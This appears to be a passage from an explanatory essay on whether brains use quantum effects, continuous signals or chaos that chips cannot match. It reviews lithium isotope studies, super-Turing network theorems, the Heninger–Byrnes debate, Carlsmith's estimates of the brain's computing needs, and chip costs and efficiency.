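This is the most direct evidence so far that a nucleus's quantum state might affect neural signals. But lithium-7 is also about a sixth heavier than lithium-6, which can change how fast ions move and react. Mouhamed, Al-Khalili and Sacchi (2026), in *Lithium isotope effects and magnetic interactions in flavin–ascorbyl radical pairs*, argue that the isotopes' opposite effects and the rapid response suggest that spin, rather than mass, is the cause, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

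Other recent results are mixed. *Effects of natural Lithium and Lithium isotopes on voltage gated sodium channel* (2025) reports no difference between the isotopes in one type of cell and very small differences in neurons grown from stem cells. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* (2023) reports that the isotopes have different effects on how mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, handle calcium. Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* and wrote that whether a useful quantum effect exists is still "to be determined". They cite no repetition of the ketamine experiment, and note that nobody has tested whether the mitochondrial effect changes signals in living neurons.

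Even if nuclear spin explains the isotope results, Posner molecules may not be involved. Mouhamed and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism involving two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The electrons' spins can point in the same direction or in opposite directions, and this affects which chemical products form. A nearby lithium nucleus changes how readily the electrons switch between the two arrangements. So far this is a computer model, but if it is right, a brain simulation may need only slightly different reaction rates for the two isotopes.

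### Would quantum computing help a brain learn?

If the brain did compute with entangled spins, ordinary chips might need an enormous amount of computation to imitate it, at least with the most direct kind of simulation. The six phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule have 2⁶ = 64 basic states. A full description of ten entangled molecules could therefore need 2⁶⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁸, and each further molecule would multiply this by 64.

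Measuring a superposition gives only one result, at random, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer at once and read out the best one. A quantum algorithm has to make the contributions of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other. This gives enormous speed-ups for problems with a suitable mathematical structure, such as factoring large numbers, and probably for simulating molecules and materials. The gain is much smaller for searching a list with no structure. To find one item among a million, an ordinary computer must check 500,000 on average, while a quantum computer needs about 800 steps.

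No learning task that brains are known to solve requires these speed-ups. People are very bad at factoring large numbers. They recognise objects and understand speech well, but artificial networks on ordinary chips can learn to do both. An ordinary learner with unlimited computing power would also generally need no more examples than a brain that used quantum computing.

Quantum computation could still speed up the search for a rule. If a learner had to find the one rule among a trillion that fits its data, and had no better method than checking each one, a quantum search would take about 800,000 steps instead of 500 billion. But the brain would have to keep a superposition intact through hundreds of thousands of precisely controlled steps. Artificial networks learn without such searches, and the brain may too.

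Quantum computers need elaborate error correction to carry out long calculations. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes similarities between the mathematics of this correction and the way groups of neurons compensate for noise. It treats the neurons as ordinary noisy components, so the similarities are not evidence of quantum computing in the brain.

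*Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) examines what information-processing tasks Posner molecules could perform in principle if Fisher is right. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) argues that Fisher's process might change the rates of reactions in the brain but would "hardly provide anything like quantum computing".

To help with learning, the spins would also have to carry information about what the brain is learning. In Fisher's proposal, the enzyme puts nearly every pair of spins into the same entangled state, whatever the animal is seeing or doing. Neural activity could affect where the molecules go and when they enter a cell, but the proposal includes no step that stores information about an experience in their spins. Without such a step, entanglement would give neurons little more than correlated randomness, which a computer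 can provide by sending the same random number to two parts of a program.

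## Do continuous signals or chaos put brains beyond digital simulation?

The voltage in a neuron can take any value within a range, while a bit is either 0 or 1. If the exact voltage matters, a computer that stores only some of its digits might simulate the neuron inaccurately. Chaos makes this worry more serious, because tiny differences in a chaotic system grow into large ones.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

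Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied what networks with exact weights could compute. Their networks have a fixed number of units, whose activity can take any value from 0 to 1. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) explains that a network's computing power depends on the kind of number used for its weights. Networks of on-off units with whole-number weights are only finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Networks with continuous activity and fractions as weights can compute whatever a Turing machine can. If the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose infinitely many digits follow no rule, the networks can compute more than a Turing machine can.

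The extra power comes from storing answers in a weight. Suppose the first binary digit of a weight is 1 if computer program number 1 eventually stops, the second is 1 if program number 2 stops, and so on. Doubling the weight moves its first digit in front of the point, where the network can copy it and remove it. Doubling again gives the second digit. After n doublings, the network has the digit that shows whether program n stops. No Turing machine can determine this for every program.

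Siegelmann and Sontag's proof uses about 1,000 units and one weight that encodes a circuit for every possible length of input. Given exponential time, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so looking up the answer for one could take a million doublings. In polynomial time the network can read far fewer of the weight's digits, but it still outperforms a Turing machine.

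However, something has to put the answers into the weight first, and no learning process that a computer can simulate could do so. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a summary of Siegelmann's research, reports that the networks become more powerful as their weights contain more information. A network could also receive uncomputable information gradually, through changes to its weights, and each weight would then need only two possible values. But a computer that received the same sequence of changes could use the same information.

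The weight must also be extraordinarily precise, since its 100th binary digit changes its value by only about 10⁻³⁰. Siegelmann and Sontag defend exact values by comparing them to the stiffness of a spring, which affects the spring's long-run behaviour even though nobody can measure it perfectly. They accept that over any finite period, which would include a human lifetime, fractional weights would produce the same qualitative behaviour.

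### What noise does to the advantage

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen added random noise to the values inside such networks and required the output to be right with a probability some fixed amount above one half. Under mild conditions, any amount of noise, however small, reduces the network to a finite automaton. This holds for networks of spiking neurons too, even with exact real weights and unlimited time. Noise blurs together states that are very close, so a limited range of values contains only finitely many states that the network can reliably distinguish.

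Gaussian noise, which is usually small but can occasionally be large, is even more damaging. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with feedback and this kind of noise cannot reliably report whether a string of unlimited length began with a 0. In effect, the noise has some chance of erasing the network's whole memory at each step. If that chance were 1%, the memory of the first symbol would have a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

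Even so, people could still remember how a sentence began, because a large network that stores many copies of the same information could have only a tiny chance of losing all of it. Maass and Sontag also found that they could protect networks that have no feedback by multiplying the weights by a large factor. This pushes each unit's output close to one of its two extremes, which makes the units nearly digital.

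A laptop is also a finite automaton, so being one doesn't put the brain at a disadvantage. If each of 100 billion neurons had four distinguishable voltages, a computer could record all their voltages at any moment in 25 gigabytes. The theorems rule out the claim that continuous values let neurons compute uncomputable functions, but they don't establish how many operations a chip would need to keep up with all those neurons. Continuous signals may also save energy, but that doesn't change what neurons can compute.

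### How many bits a voltage carries

The formula used earlier for networks of noisy neurons also applies to a single voltage. One reading carries ½·log₂(1 + S²/N²) bits, where S is the typical size of the signal and N is the typical size of the noise. London, Roth and colleagues estimated in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010) that the voltage of neurons in a rat's cortex has 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts of pure noise. If we assume that useful signals typically change the voltage by 10 millivolts, we are being generous, since a resting neuron's voltage needs to rise by only about 15 or 20 millivolts for it to fire.

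1. With 2.2 millivolts of noise, S²/N² is about 21, and a reading carries 2.2 bits.
2. With 4.5 millivolts of noise, S²/N² is about 5, and a reading carries 1.3 bits.

Once the signal is well above the noise, each further bit of precision requires halving the noise. A neuron can reduce noise by averaging, but averaging 100 independent readings of a steady signal adds only about three bits. Standard computer numbers have 8, 16 or 32 bits, so a chip can easily store a voltage more precisely than a neuron can use it.

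Synapses can store a little more. In 2015, Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus. The synapses in each pair connected the same two neurons, so they had the same history. Their sizes typically differed by so little that the random error was about 8%, while sizes across all the synapses varied by a factor of about 60. If neighbouring levels must be about 17% apart, roughly twice the error, that range has room for 26 levels (1.17²⁶ is about 60), or 4.7 bits per synapse.

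### Errors that double

Chaos could make small details matter even if no neuron can detect them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The doubling procedure that reads the digits of a weight is a simple example. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each interval and drops any whole-number part. After eight intervals, a sequence that starts at 0.3 is at 0.8, while one that starts at 0.301 is at 0.056.

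| Error at the start | Intervals until the prediction is useless |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | about 10 |
| One millionth | about 20 |
| One billionth | about 30 |

Each additional bit of precision halves the starting error and extends the prediction by one interval. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten intervals.

*Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives measured doubling times for errors. In connected neurons from a guinea pig's inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Predicting these cells for one more second would take another 100 to 200 bits of precision, making the initial error 10³⁰ to 10⁶⁰ times smaller. In human epileptic seizures, the doubling time was 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

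No instrument could measure the cells that precisely, but the obstacle is measurement rather than computation. If a computer had the exact starting state and rules, it could follow the cells for another second by carrying 200 more bits in each number. That would slow its arithmetic by far less than a factor of 2²⁰⁰, so chaos alone doesn't give neurons an exponential advantage over chips.

### One extra spike in the cortex

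London and colleagues tested how strongly the cortex amplifies small changes. They recorded from neurons in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, and found that a single extra spike in one neuron detectably raised the local network's firing rate. They estimated that the extra spike produces about 28 more among the neurons that neuron connects to. If each of those 28 had the same effect, there would be 784 in the next round and more than 600,000 two rounds later. Inhibition prevents this growth, but the exact pattern of firing could soon be very different from what it would have been without the extra spike.

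They concluded that the brain mostly can't rely on the precise timing of individual spikes and more probably uses the rate at which neurons fire. Precise timing could still work with very large, sudden voltage changes that stand out from the noise, but these were very rare in the recordings. On this view, amplified noise is an obstacle the brain has to overcome, not a source of computing power.

Other evidence complicates this conclusion. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from neurons in the same part of the cortex while mice touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as theoretically possible. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes experiments that used light to add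 spikes to single neurons in awake mice. The effects spread widely, but the experimenters could still work out from the network's activity where the spikes had started. An extra spike can therefore carry information, not just add noise.

Irregular firing also does not prove that a network is chaotic. Models of the cortex often assume that excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, which makes neurons fire irregularly. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) found chaos in one model so intense that its spike patterns would lose almost all information except the immediate response to a stimulus. But *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) notes that some similar networks fire irregularly even though small disturbances shrink. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) reports that cells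 in strongly chaotic networks can still respond to a changing input with precisely timed spikes for short periods.

### Heninger and Byrnes

Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* that emulating a whole brain "seems impossible" on an ordinary computer. Engineers design chips so that microscopic randomness cannot affect a bit, but brains have no such protection. Heninger claimed that brains are chaotic at every intermediate scale, so microscopic fluctuations do not average out and can affect behaviour. Heninger also doubted that a deterministic program with a simple random number generator could be a good model of a person.

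Heninger and Aysja Johnson explain this doubt in *The Power of Intelligence*. In a simple chaotic system, a program can often reproduce the typical behaviour without predicting the details. But in some systems the typical behaviour also changes unpredictably, or depends on how the system started. If neurons are like this, a model with a few variables per neuron might not be good enough. An emulation would have to include proteins, and if proteins also amplify tiny fluctuations, it might need quantum calculations of atoms.

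The claim about scales goes further than the evidence. AI Impacts found both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at most scales, from cells to the whole brain, and said this made it hard to tell whether small differences between atoms are amplified at each scale until they affect behaviour.

Steven Byrnes, who proposed that the brain has separate learning and steering subsystems, replied to Heninger in the comments. He argued that people can invent quantum mechanics because their brains run algorithms suited to that kind of work, and that chaos is not a "useful, load-bearing ingredient in any algorithm". AI researchers who want better algorithms, he added, don't look for more chaos. He also repeated the argument that a method able to learn rocket engineering can't be impossibly intricate. In his view, chaos might be a side effect of how brains work, but it would not explain why they work. In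 another discussion, Byrnes granted that chaos could do whatever a random number generator can do.

Heninger answered that an "algorithm" might not be something a person could write as an ordinary computer program. Quantum bits obey different dynamics from ordinary bits, which is why a quantum computer can factor large numbers much faster. Brains might also be made of things whose dynamics differ from those of bits. Heninger thought it likely that an accurate description of them would ultimately have to be quantum, but was not very confident in the analogy.

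Byrnes agreed that this was coherent and set out what would have to be true:

1. Human-like intelligence depends heavily on solving some particular subproblem.
2. Neurons have physical properties that let them solve it very quickly, perhaps because the behaviour of proteins in their membranes happens to match the mathematics.
3. Chips can solve it only with an enormous amount of computing.

Byrnes saw no reason to believe this and found it very implausible. Heninger had not suggested a subproblem or a property of neurons that would solve it. Byrnes added that before anyone had a quantum computer, mathematicians already knew how to factor numbers using the quantum method's key step, but they couldn't do that step quickly. Nobody knew how to build a superintelligent agent, even one that ran slowly, so Byrnes concluded that the obstacle was not unsuitable chips.

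Heninger replied with a simpler argument. Every known case of human intelligence involves a brain, brains consist of neurons, and neurons behave very differently from bits, so the differences may matter for some of what brains do. Computers may achieve similar intelligence, but Heninger said that nobody had yet reproduced even a very simple brain, such as that of *C. elegans*, the worm with 302 neurons used as the example in the original post. On Byrnes's last point, Heninger thought we lacked both the method and the hardware to run a model of neurons quickly.

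Heninger is right that both could be missing. Not knowing how the brain learns doesn't show that chips could run its method efficiently. But the simpler argument gives no reason to single out dynamics. Every known human intelligence also runs at about 37°C and uses salt water, and those differences from chips may not matter. The lack of a working artificial worm is evidence that copying a nervous system is hard, partly because researchers must measure how each cell behaves. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, since programs on ordinary chips now do advanced mathematics and write software without copying any brain.

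But Byrnes was too dismissive of chaos. In 2009, David Sussillo and Larry Abbott trained artificial networks to produce patterns such as walking movements, and found that training worked better when the networks were chaotic beforehand. The spontaneous activity gave the training many different signals to combine, and the training then suppressed the chaos. AI Impacts describes experiments in which activity in a rabbit's smell system was chaotic until the rabbit smelled something familiar, and then the activity settled into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis suggesting that chaos could help brains estimate how likely different possibilities are.

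Sussillo and Abbott's networks ran on ordinary computers, so chaos can be useful without being an exotic property. To support Heninger's position, a useful form of chaos would also have to meet Byrnes's third condition, and nobody has identified one that does.

### Predicting a brain or matching its abilities

Suppose we made two perfect copies of a person's brain and gave them the same experiences. Random movements of molecules would soon make them differ slightly. If errors doubled every 10 milliseconds, a difference of one part in 10³⁰ would become large within about a second. The copies would then have different thoughts and make different mistakes, but we would expect both to be able to learn to drive.

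The ability to learn can't depend on one exact sequence of microscopic events, because even a perfect biological copy of a brain would not repeat it. A digital copy would also diverge from the original, but the original would take a different course too if it could start again. Chaos makes it hopeless to predict someone's exact thoughts next week, but a machine wouldn't need to predict them to learn as well as people do.

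Weather is similar. According to Heninger and Johnson, forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. A simulation can still produce realistic storms long after that, but not on the right dates.

Their point about changing statistics is a better objection, since an inaccurate model might drift into states that no healthy brain enters. But a learning machine doesn't have to match any particular brain's statistics either. People's brains differ in size, wiring and experience, yet nearly all of them learn a language. A machine needs only the features that make learning possible. If some process inside neurons is one of them, the machine needs a process that does the same job, which may or may not require simulating proteins. We would have to find out which proteins affect learning and how, and we can't learn that from the presence of chaos.

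Heninger and Johnson treat brain emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of building general AI. If emulation is harder than people thought, the upper bound rises, but there may still be an easier way to build it.

### The cost of simulating a neuron's equations

A theorem from 2026 seems to give Heninger's side a more precise argument. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, studied the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell:

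τₘ·dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

τₛ·dI/dt = −I + Iₑ

The voltage V drifts back to its resting value while the current I pushes it up. The current fades unless an outside input Iₑ renews it. The constants τₘ and τₛ determine how quickly V returns to rest and I fades, respectively. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

The theorem is that for some inputs that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, calculating the resulting voltage to n binary digits takes longer than any polynomial in n. The proof assumes that FP ≠ #P, which means roughly that no fast method can always count the solutions to a puzzle, even when each proposed solution is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this, and it would follow from the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP.

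The voltage is hard to calculate because it depends on the total input over time. For example, one second could be divided into 2¹⁰⁰ tiny slots, one for each combination of answers to a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices. The input has a small bump in a slot if that combination solves the puzzle. The input at any moment is easy to find, since it takes only one check. But the final voltage depends on all the bumps, so calculating it precisely enough would reveal how many solutions there are. The actual proof builds on a 1984 theorem by Harvey Friedman, which shows that adding up a smooth, easily computed function can be as hard as counting those solutions.

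A living neuron could not use this. Each bump would last about 10⁻³⁰ seconds, far less time than an ion channel takes to open. It would change the voltage by less than one part in 2¹⁰⁰, while noise leaves a real voltage with only about two useful bits. A basic simulation advances in small time steps and typically needs twice as many to halve its error. Ten binary digits of accuracy might take about 1,000 steps, which a chip can do easily, but 100 digits would take about 10³⁰.

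Fono and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows difficult inputs exist but doesn't identify one, and that it doesn't cover typical inputs. They also note that the extra computation might be negligible at low accuracy, or might be needed only after the neuron has fired. But they warn that simulating the model could be infeasible if someone needs very accurate spike times. The same kind of theorem also applies to a resistor connected to a capacitor, so it doesn't show anything special about neurons.

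Chaos amplifies small errors. If errors in a brain doubled every 10 milliseconds, a voltage's 100th binary digit could affect which neurons fire a second later, so predicting one brain exactly might require the accuracy at which the theorem applies. But a living brain learns even though noise keeps changing those digits.

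## Could chips match the brain's computing at an affordable cost?

The weakest form of the exotic hypothesis is that chips can do everything neurons do, but at a cost that is higher by a large constant factor. Testing this requires estimating how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to match the brain, and how much those operations would cost.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's FLOP/s

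The best-known attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every task a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be lower, since another method might do the same tasks with less computing.

The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts. Carlsmith's summary of the work gives roughly these steps:

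1. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.
2. Modelling the effect of one arriving spike takes 1 to 100 operations, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total.
3. Modelling when a neuron fires takes 100 to a million FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. Carlsmith's best guess is that it fits within the same 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike, partly because synapses change slowly. Ordinary signalling also uses more than half of the cortex's energy, so if computing were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the computing needed. The energy argument is weak evidence, because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computing to simulate. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond,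 instead of only when a spike arrives, each operation per update would add 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Detailed models of single neurons also lead to higher estimates. The 2021 network that imitated a rat neuron needed about 20 billion FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The much smaller branched model needed 16 million FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the same number of neurons, which is still above Carlsmith's range.

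The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and networks that predict its output more accurately use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

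Carlsmith also based estimates on an image-recognition network that needs 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. For the middle estimate, he assumed that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computing, and that this task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls the assumptions "very made-up".

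The limit method estimates a maximum for the brain's computing from its energy use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, no computer could do more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on that power. Matching a brain could still take more computing than this, because a physical process might erase few bits but take many operations to imitate. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared the limit to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in a US election. Kaplan still thought the limit was a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

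The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that this speed often limits a computer's performance as much as arithmetic does. The group counted spikes crossing synapses as steps through a network, then converted steps per second to FLOP/s by multiplying by 500 to 600, the typical ratio in supercomputers.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
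|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, from AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These judgements assume that a model can leave out most of what happens inside cells. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which is infeasible. The cost therefore depends mostly on how much of the detail inside cells a model has to include.

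### What current chips provide

The chipmaker NVIDIA says its Rubin chip, which went into production in 2026, does 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of them, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. The table assumes that the chips run at full speed and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| If a brain's work takes | Rubin chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
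|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1/400 | 6 watts | under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1/4 | 625 watts | 6 cents |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 25 | 63 kilowatts | $6 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 250,000 | 625 megawatts | $62,500 |

If Carlsmith's lowest mechanistic estimate is right, chips can already match the brain's computing using less than the brain's 20 watts. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, chips need about 30 times as much power as the brain, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s they need about 3,000 times as much. So we can't compare the brain's efficiency with a chip's until we know how much computing the brain's work requires.

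A single data centre could reach even 10²¹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, projected that the largest would pass the equivalent of a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips in July 2026. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a million would do about 10²¹. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the largest site's computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Matching one brain's learning at that scale would be physically possible but extremely expensive.

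### A worked example

The cost depends on the number of parameters as well as the amount of arithmetic. Modeling each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons with 8,000 parameters, enough to imitate a simulated rat neuron, would take about 130 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's projections of training speed use a model with 10 trillion, about a thirteenth as many.

At one byte each, the parameters take up 128 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing them takes 445 chips. The model uses each parameter every millisecond, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fifteen chips could do that with 8-bit numbers, so 445 seem more than enough.

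But a chip must also read its parameters from memory. At 19.2 terabytes per second, reading 288 gigabytes takes 15 milliseconds, so the 445 chips would run the model 15 times too slowly. Running it in real time would take about 6,700 chips and 17 megawatts, with over 99% of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

Chips can avoid much of this waste by using each parameter for many copies of the model at once. The 445 chips have enough arithmetic for about 450 copies running at a fifteenth of normal speed, equivalent to 30 brains in real time. The power then falls to about 37 kilowatts per brain. However, the copies can share parameters only if they are identical. If each copy learned from its own experience, it would need memory for its own parameters, unless the copies pooled what they learned.

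The parameters in this example don't cover learning, because the rat neuron had fixed synapses. One extra byte per parameter to track recent activity would double the memory. The example also leaves out the wiring diagram, and a plain list of connections could need several times as much memory as the parameters. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a brain-sized simulation, couldn't store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the wiring at every step. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design has 12,000 terabytes of memory on its Rubin chips alone.

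The count of 16 billion neurons also leaves out the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, and human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. But many neurons may do overlapping work, and a learning machine would not have to copy all of them.

### Is the brain near the limits of physics?

Jacob Cannell, whose theory of a universal learning machine came up earlier, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as a practical computer of its size can be. This seems odd at first. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, each one uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about seven million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Cannell's reply is that useful operations need much more than the minimum for one bit. The argument uses electronvolts (eV), and the Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV:

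1. A switch that uses only 0.02 eV gives the wrong result almost half the time. Making it reliable takes about 1 eV.
2. A wire loses about that much energy per bit for every nanometre the signal travels. With all the brain's wiring carrying about 10 bits per second, this comes to about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.
3. A synapse multiplies signals by letting charged particles through. To be as precise as an 8-bit number, it needs about 100,000 particles, at roughly 0.1 eV each. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, this takes another 0.1 to 1 watts.

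Cannell puts the brain's own power at about 10 watts, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three steps. Representing a bit reliably may take 1 eV, but a computer could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Information can move any distance without using energy, as it does on a hard drive drifting through space, and superconducting wires or light could carry signals with much smaller losses than ordinary wires. Multiplication doesn't need large numbers of particles either. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally has a theoretical minimum energy of under 0.32 eV, compared with thousands of eV for the analogue version.

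Cannell answered that the claim was only about conventional computers, which do not recover the energy they use, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. The critics are right about the physics, because nothing in thermodynamics requires a computer to work as neurons do. Cannell may still be right that nobody will soon build a practical machine that does much better, but that engineering forecast depends on rough estimates of how precise synapses are and how much they compute.

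Physicists who spoke to Carlsmith also doubted that neurons come near the fundamental limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel notes that the nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. David Wolpert says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that a neuron needs very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre.

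Cannell estimates that a 2021 graphics chip could do about as many operations per second as a brain while using about 30 times the power, so his view doesn't imply that neurons have special properties. Even a much larger power gap might not matter. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* points out that a machine with human abilities would still be affordable to run if it used 1,000 times a brain's power, which would be 20 kilowatts, or $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

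### Why brains use so little power

The most important reason is probably that a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. A graphics chip keeps most of its weights in separate memory and has to fetch them. Cannell calculates that moving a brain-sized network's 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres takes about 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts, not counting the energy for arithmetic. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has roughly 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

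Brains also save energy because neurons are slow and fire rarely. A neuron that fires once a second leaves its synapses idle nearly all the time, whereas a standard chip often uses the full energy of a multiplication to multiply by zero. Neurons work at around 0.07 volts and chips at nearly 1 volt. The energy needed to charge a given wire grows with the square of the voltage, so charging it at the chip's voltage takes about 200 times as much. Chips need the higher voltage to switch quickly and keep errors rare.

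Neurons tolerate errors instead. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo explains in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) that a single neuron's signal may be precise to only about 1%, but brains compensate by averaging many neurons. The same noise also provides randomness, so brains don't have to generate it separately. Engineers could use these methods in chips too. Marblestone told Patel that hardware companies would probably try to put memory beside computation, lower the voltage and allow some randomness.

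### What chips do better

Luo estimates that a computer performs basic operations about 10 million times faster than a neuron, which can perform at most about 1,000 per second. As the worked example shows, a large network can't use all of this speed if it has to wait for data from memory. Smaller networks can use it fully, and so can tasks that need many steps in sequence.

Chips also make it easy to copy what a system has learned. An engineer can read, save or change any weight in an artificial network, so a company can pay to train a network once and run thousands of copies. Brains can't be copied, so every person has to learn to read from scratch. Marblestone called this an obvious downside of the brain, along with the lack of direct access to its neurons and synapses.

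This makes it easier to afford learning that needs a lot of computation. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has done about 10²⁴ operations in that time. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre could do that many in under two hours at full speed. It would need a week if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and about 200 years at 10²¹. To fit 30 years of learning into hours or days, the computer would have to learn from many experiences in parallel, which might not work as well as learning from them in order.

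### Chips that imitate the brain's economies

Neuromorphic chips use some of the brain's methods. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, keeps memory next to its artificial neurons and does most of its work only when a signal arrives. Analogue chips go further and use the physical behaviour of their circuits to do arithmetic. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. So the chip multiplies and adds without moving the weights.

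In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues redesigned a language model with 370 million parameters to avoid the usual matrix multiplications and ran it on Loihi 2. In preliminary measurements, it produced text up to three times as fast as a standard type of model on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. These gains are useful, but far smaller than the factor of thousands that some estimates of the brain's advantage imply.

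Claims for analogue hardware are larger, but they rely more on projections. Nathan Leroux and colleagues designed an analogue circuit for attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with earlier ones. They estimated that it would use up to 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. But they simulated the circuit rather than building a full chip, and attention is only part of a language model's computation. Microsoft researchers built a small computer that uses light and analogue electronics, and it classified simple images of digits and clothes. They projected that a large version would be about 100 times as efficient as leading graphics chips.

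Analogue devices are also noisy, which can make a trained network less accurate. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere reduced this problem in 2025 by retraining language models with up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate the noise. The models then performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. The retraining took place on ordinary digital chips.

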